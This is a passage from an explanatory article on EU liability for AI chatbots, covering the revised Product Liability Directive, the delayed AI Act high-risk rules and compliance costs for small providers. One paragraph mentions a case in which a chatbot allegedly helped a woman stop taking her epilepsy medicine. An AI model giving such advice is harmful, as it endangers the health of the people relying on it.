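As under American strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements could count as such rules, so the delay to the high-risk rules may also weaken some compensation claims before December 2027. Both the Ghent firm and the Lyon start-up could be liable for an injury if a defect in the model made the bot defective.

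The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A case like Bowen Wan's, in which a chatbot allegedly helped a woman stop her epilepsy medicine, would involve a kind of damage it covers. The directive would not cover Jake Moffatt's lost refund, a rejected job application or a false accusation that harmed only someone's reputation.

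Wrong advice may still lead to a legal dispute, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian woman who had injured her skin by following a newspaper's advice to apply grated horseradish for hours. It held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper defective. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are like the newspaper's advice. The claimant could reply that the software generated the advice for her personally and that its design was faulty. Her argument seems stronger when the company could have prevented the answer.

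### Cost and complexity

Critics' objection that the rules cost too much for small companies is fairly weak for the four basic duties. Suppose the start-up's chips perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost €2.50 an hour. Training the model would take about 333,000 chip-hours and cost roughly €830,000. If the documentation took 40 working days at €600 a day, it would cost €24,000, about 3% of the training cost. A provider also needs most of this information to train and sell a model competently.

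The Commission has tried to keep small companies outside the rules altogether. After a consultation, it changed its proposed threshold for general-purpose models because several models below 10^23 operations came from universities and non-profit groups. The one-third test excludes nearly every business that fine-tunes a model.

A better objection is that the rules are complex. If a manager at the furniture chain starts using a bot to sort applications, the chain can go from having almost no duties to being the provider of a high-risk system, and it might need a lawyer just to find that out. Companies that comply carefully also have to keep up with guidelines, a voluntary code, technical standards that are not all ready, and liability law that differs somewhat between countries.

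The EU partly accepted this objection. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce its burden, and Mayer Brown notes that legislators delayed the high-risk rules so that standards and support would be ready in time. Companies can reasonably ask for a standard before they have to meet it. But the delay means applicants will wait 16 months longer for protections that were due in August 2026, while employers are already using the software.
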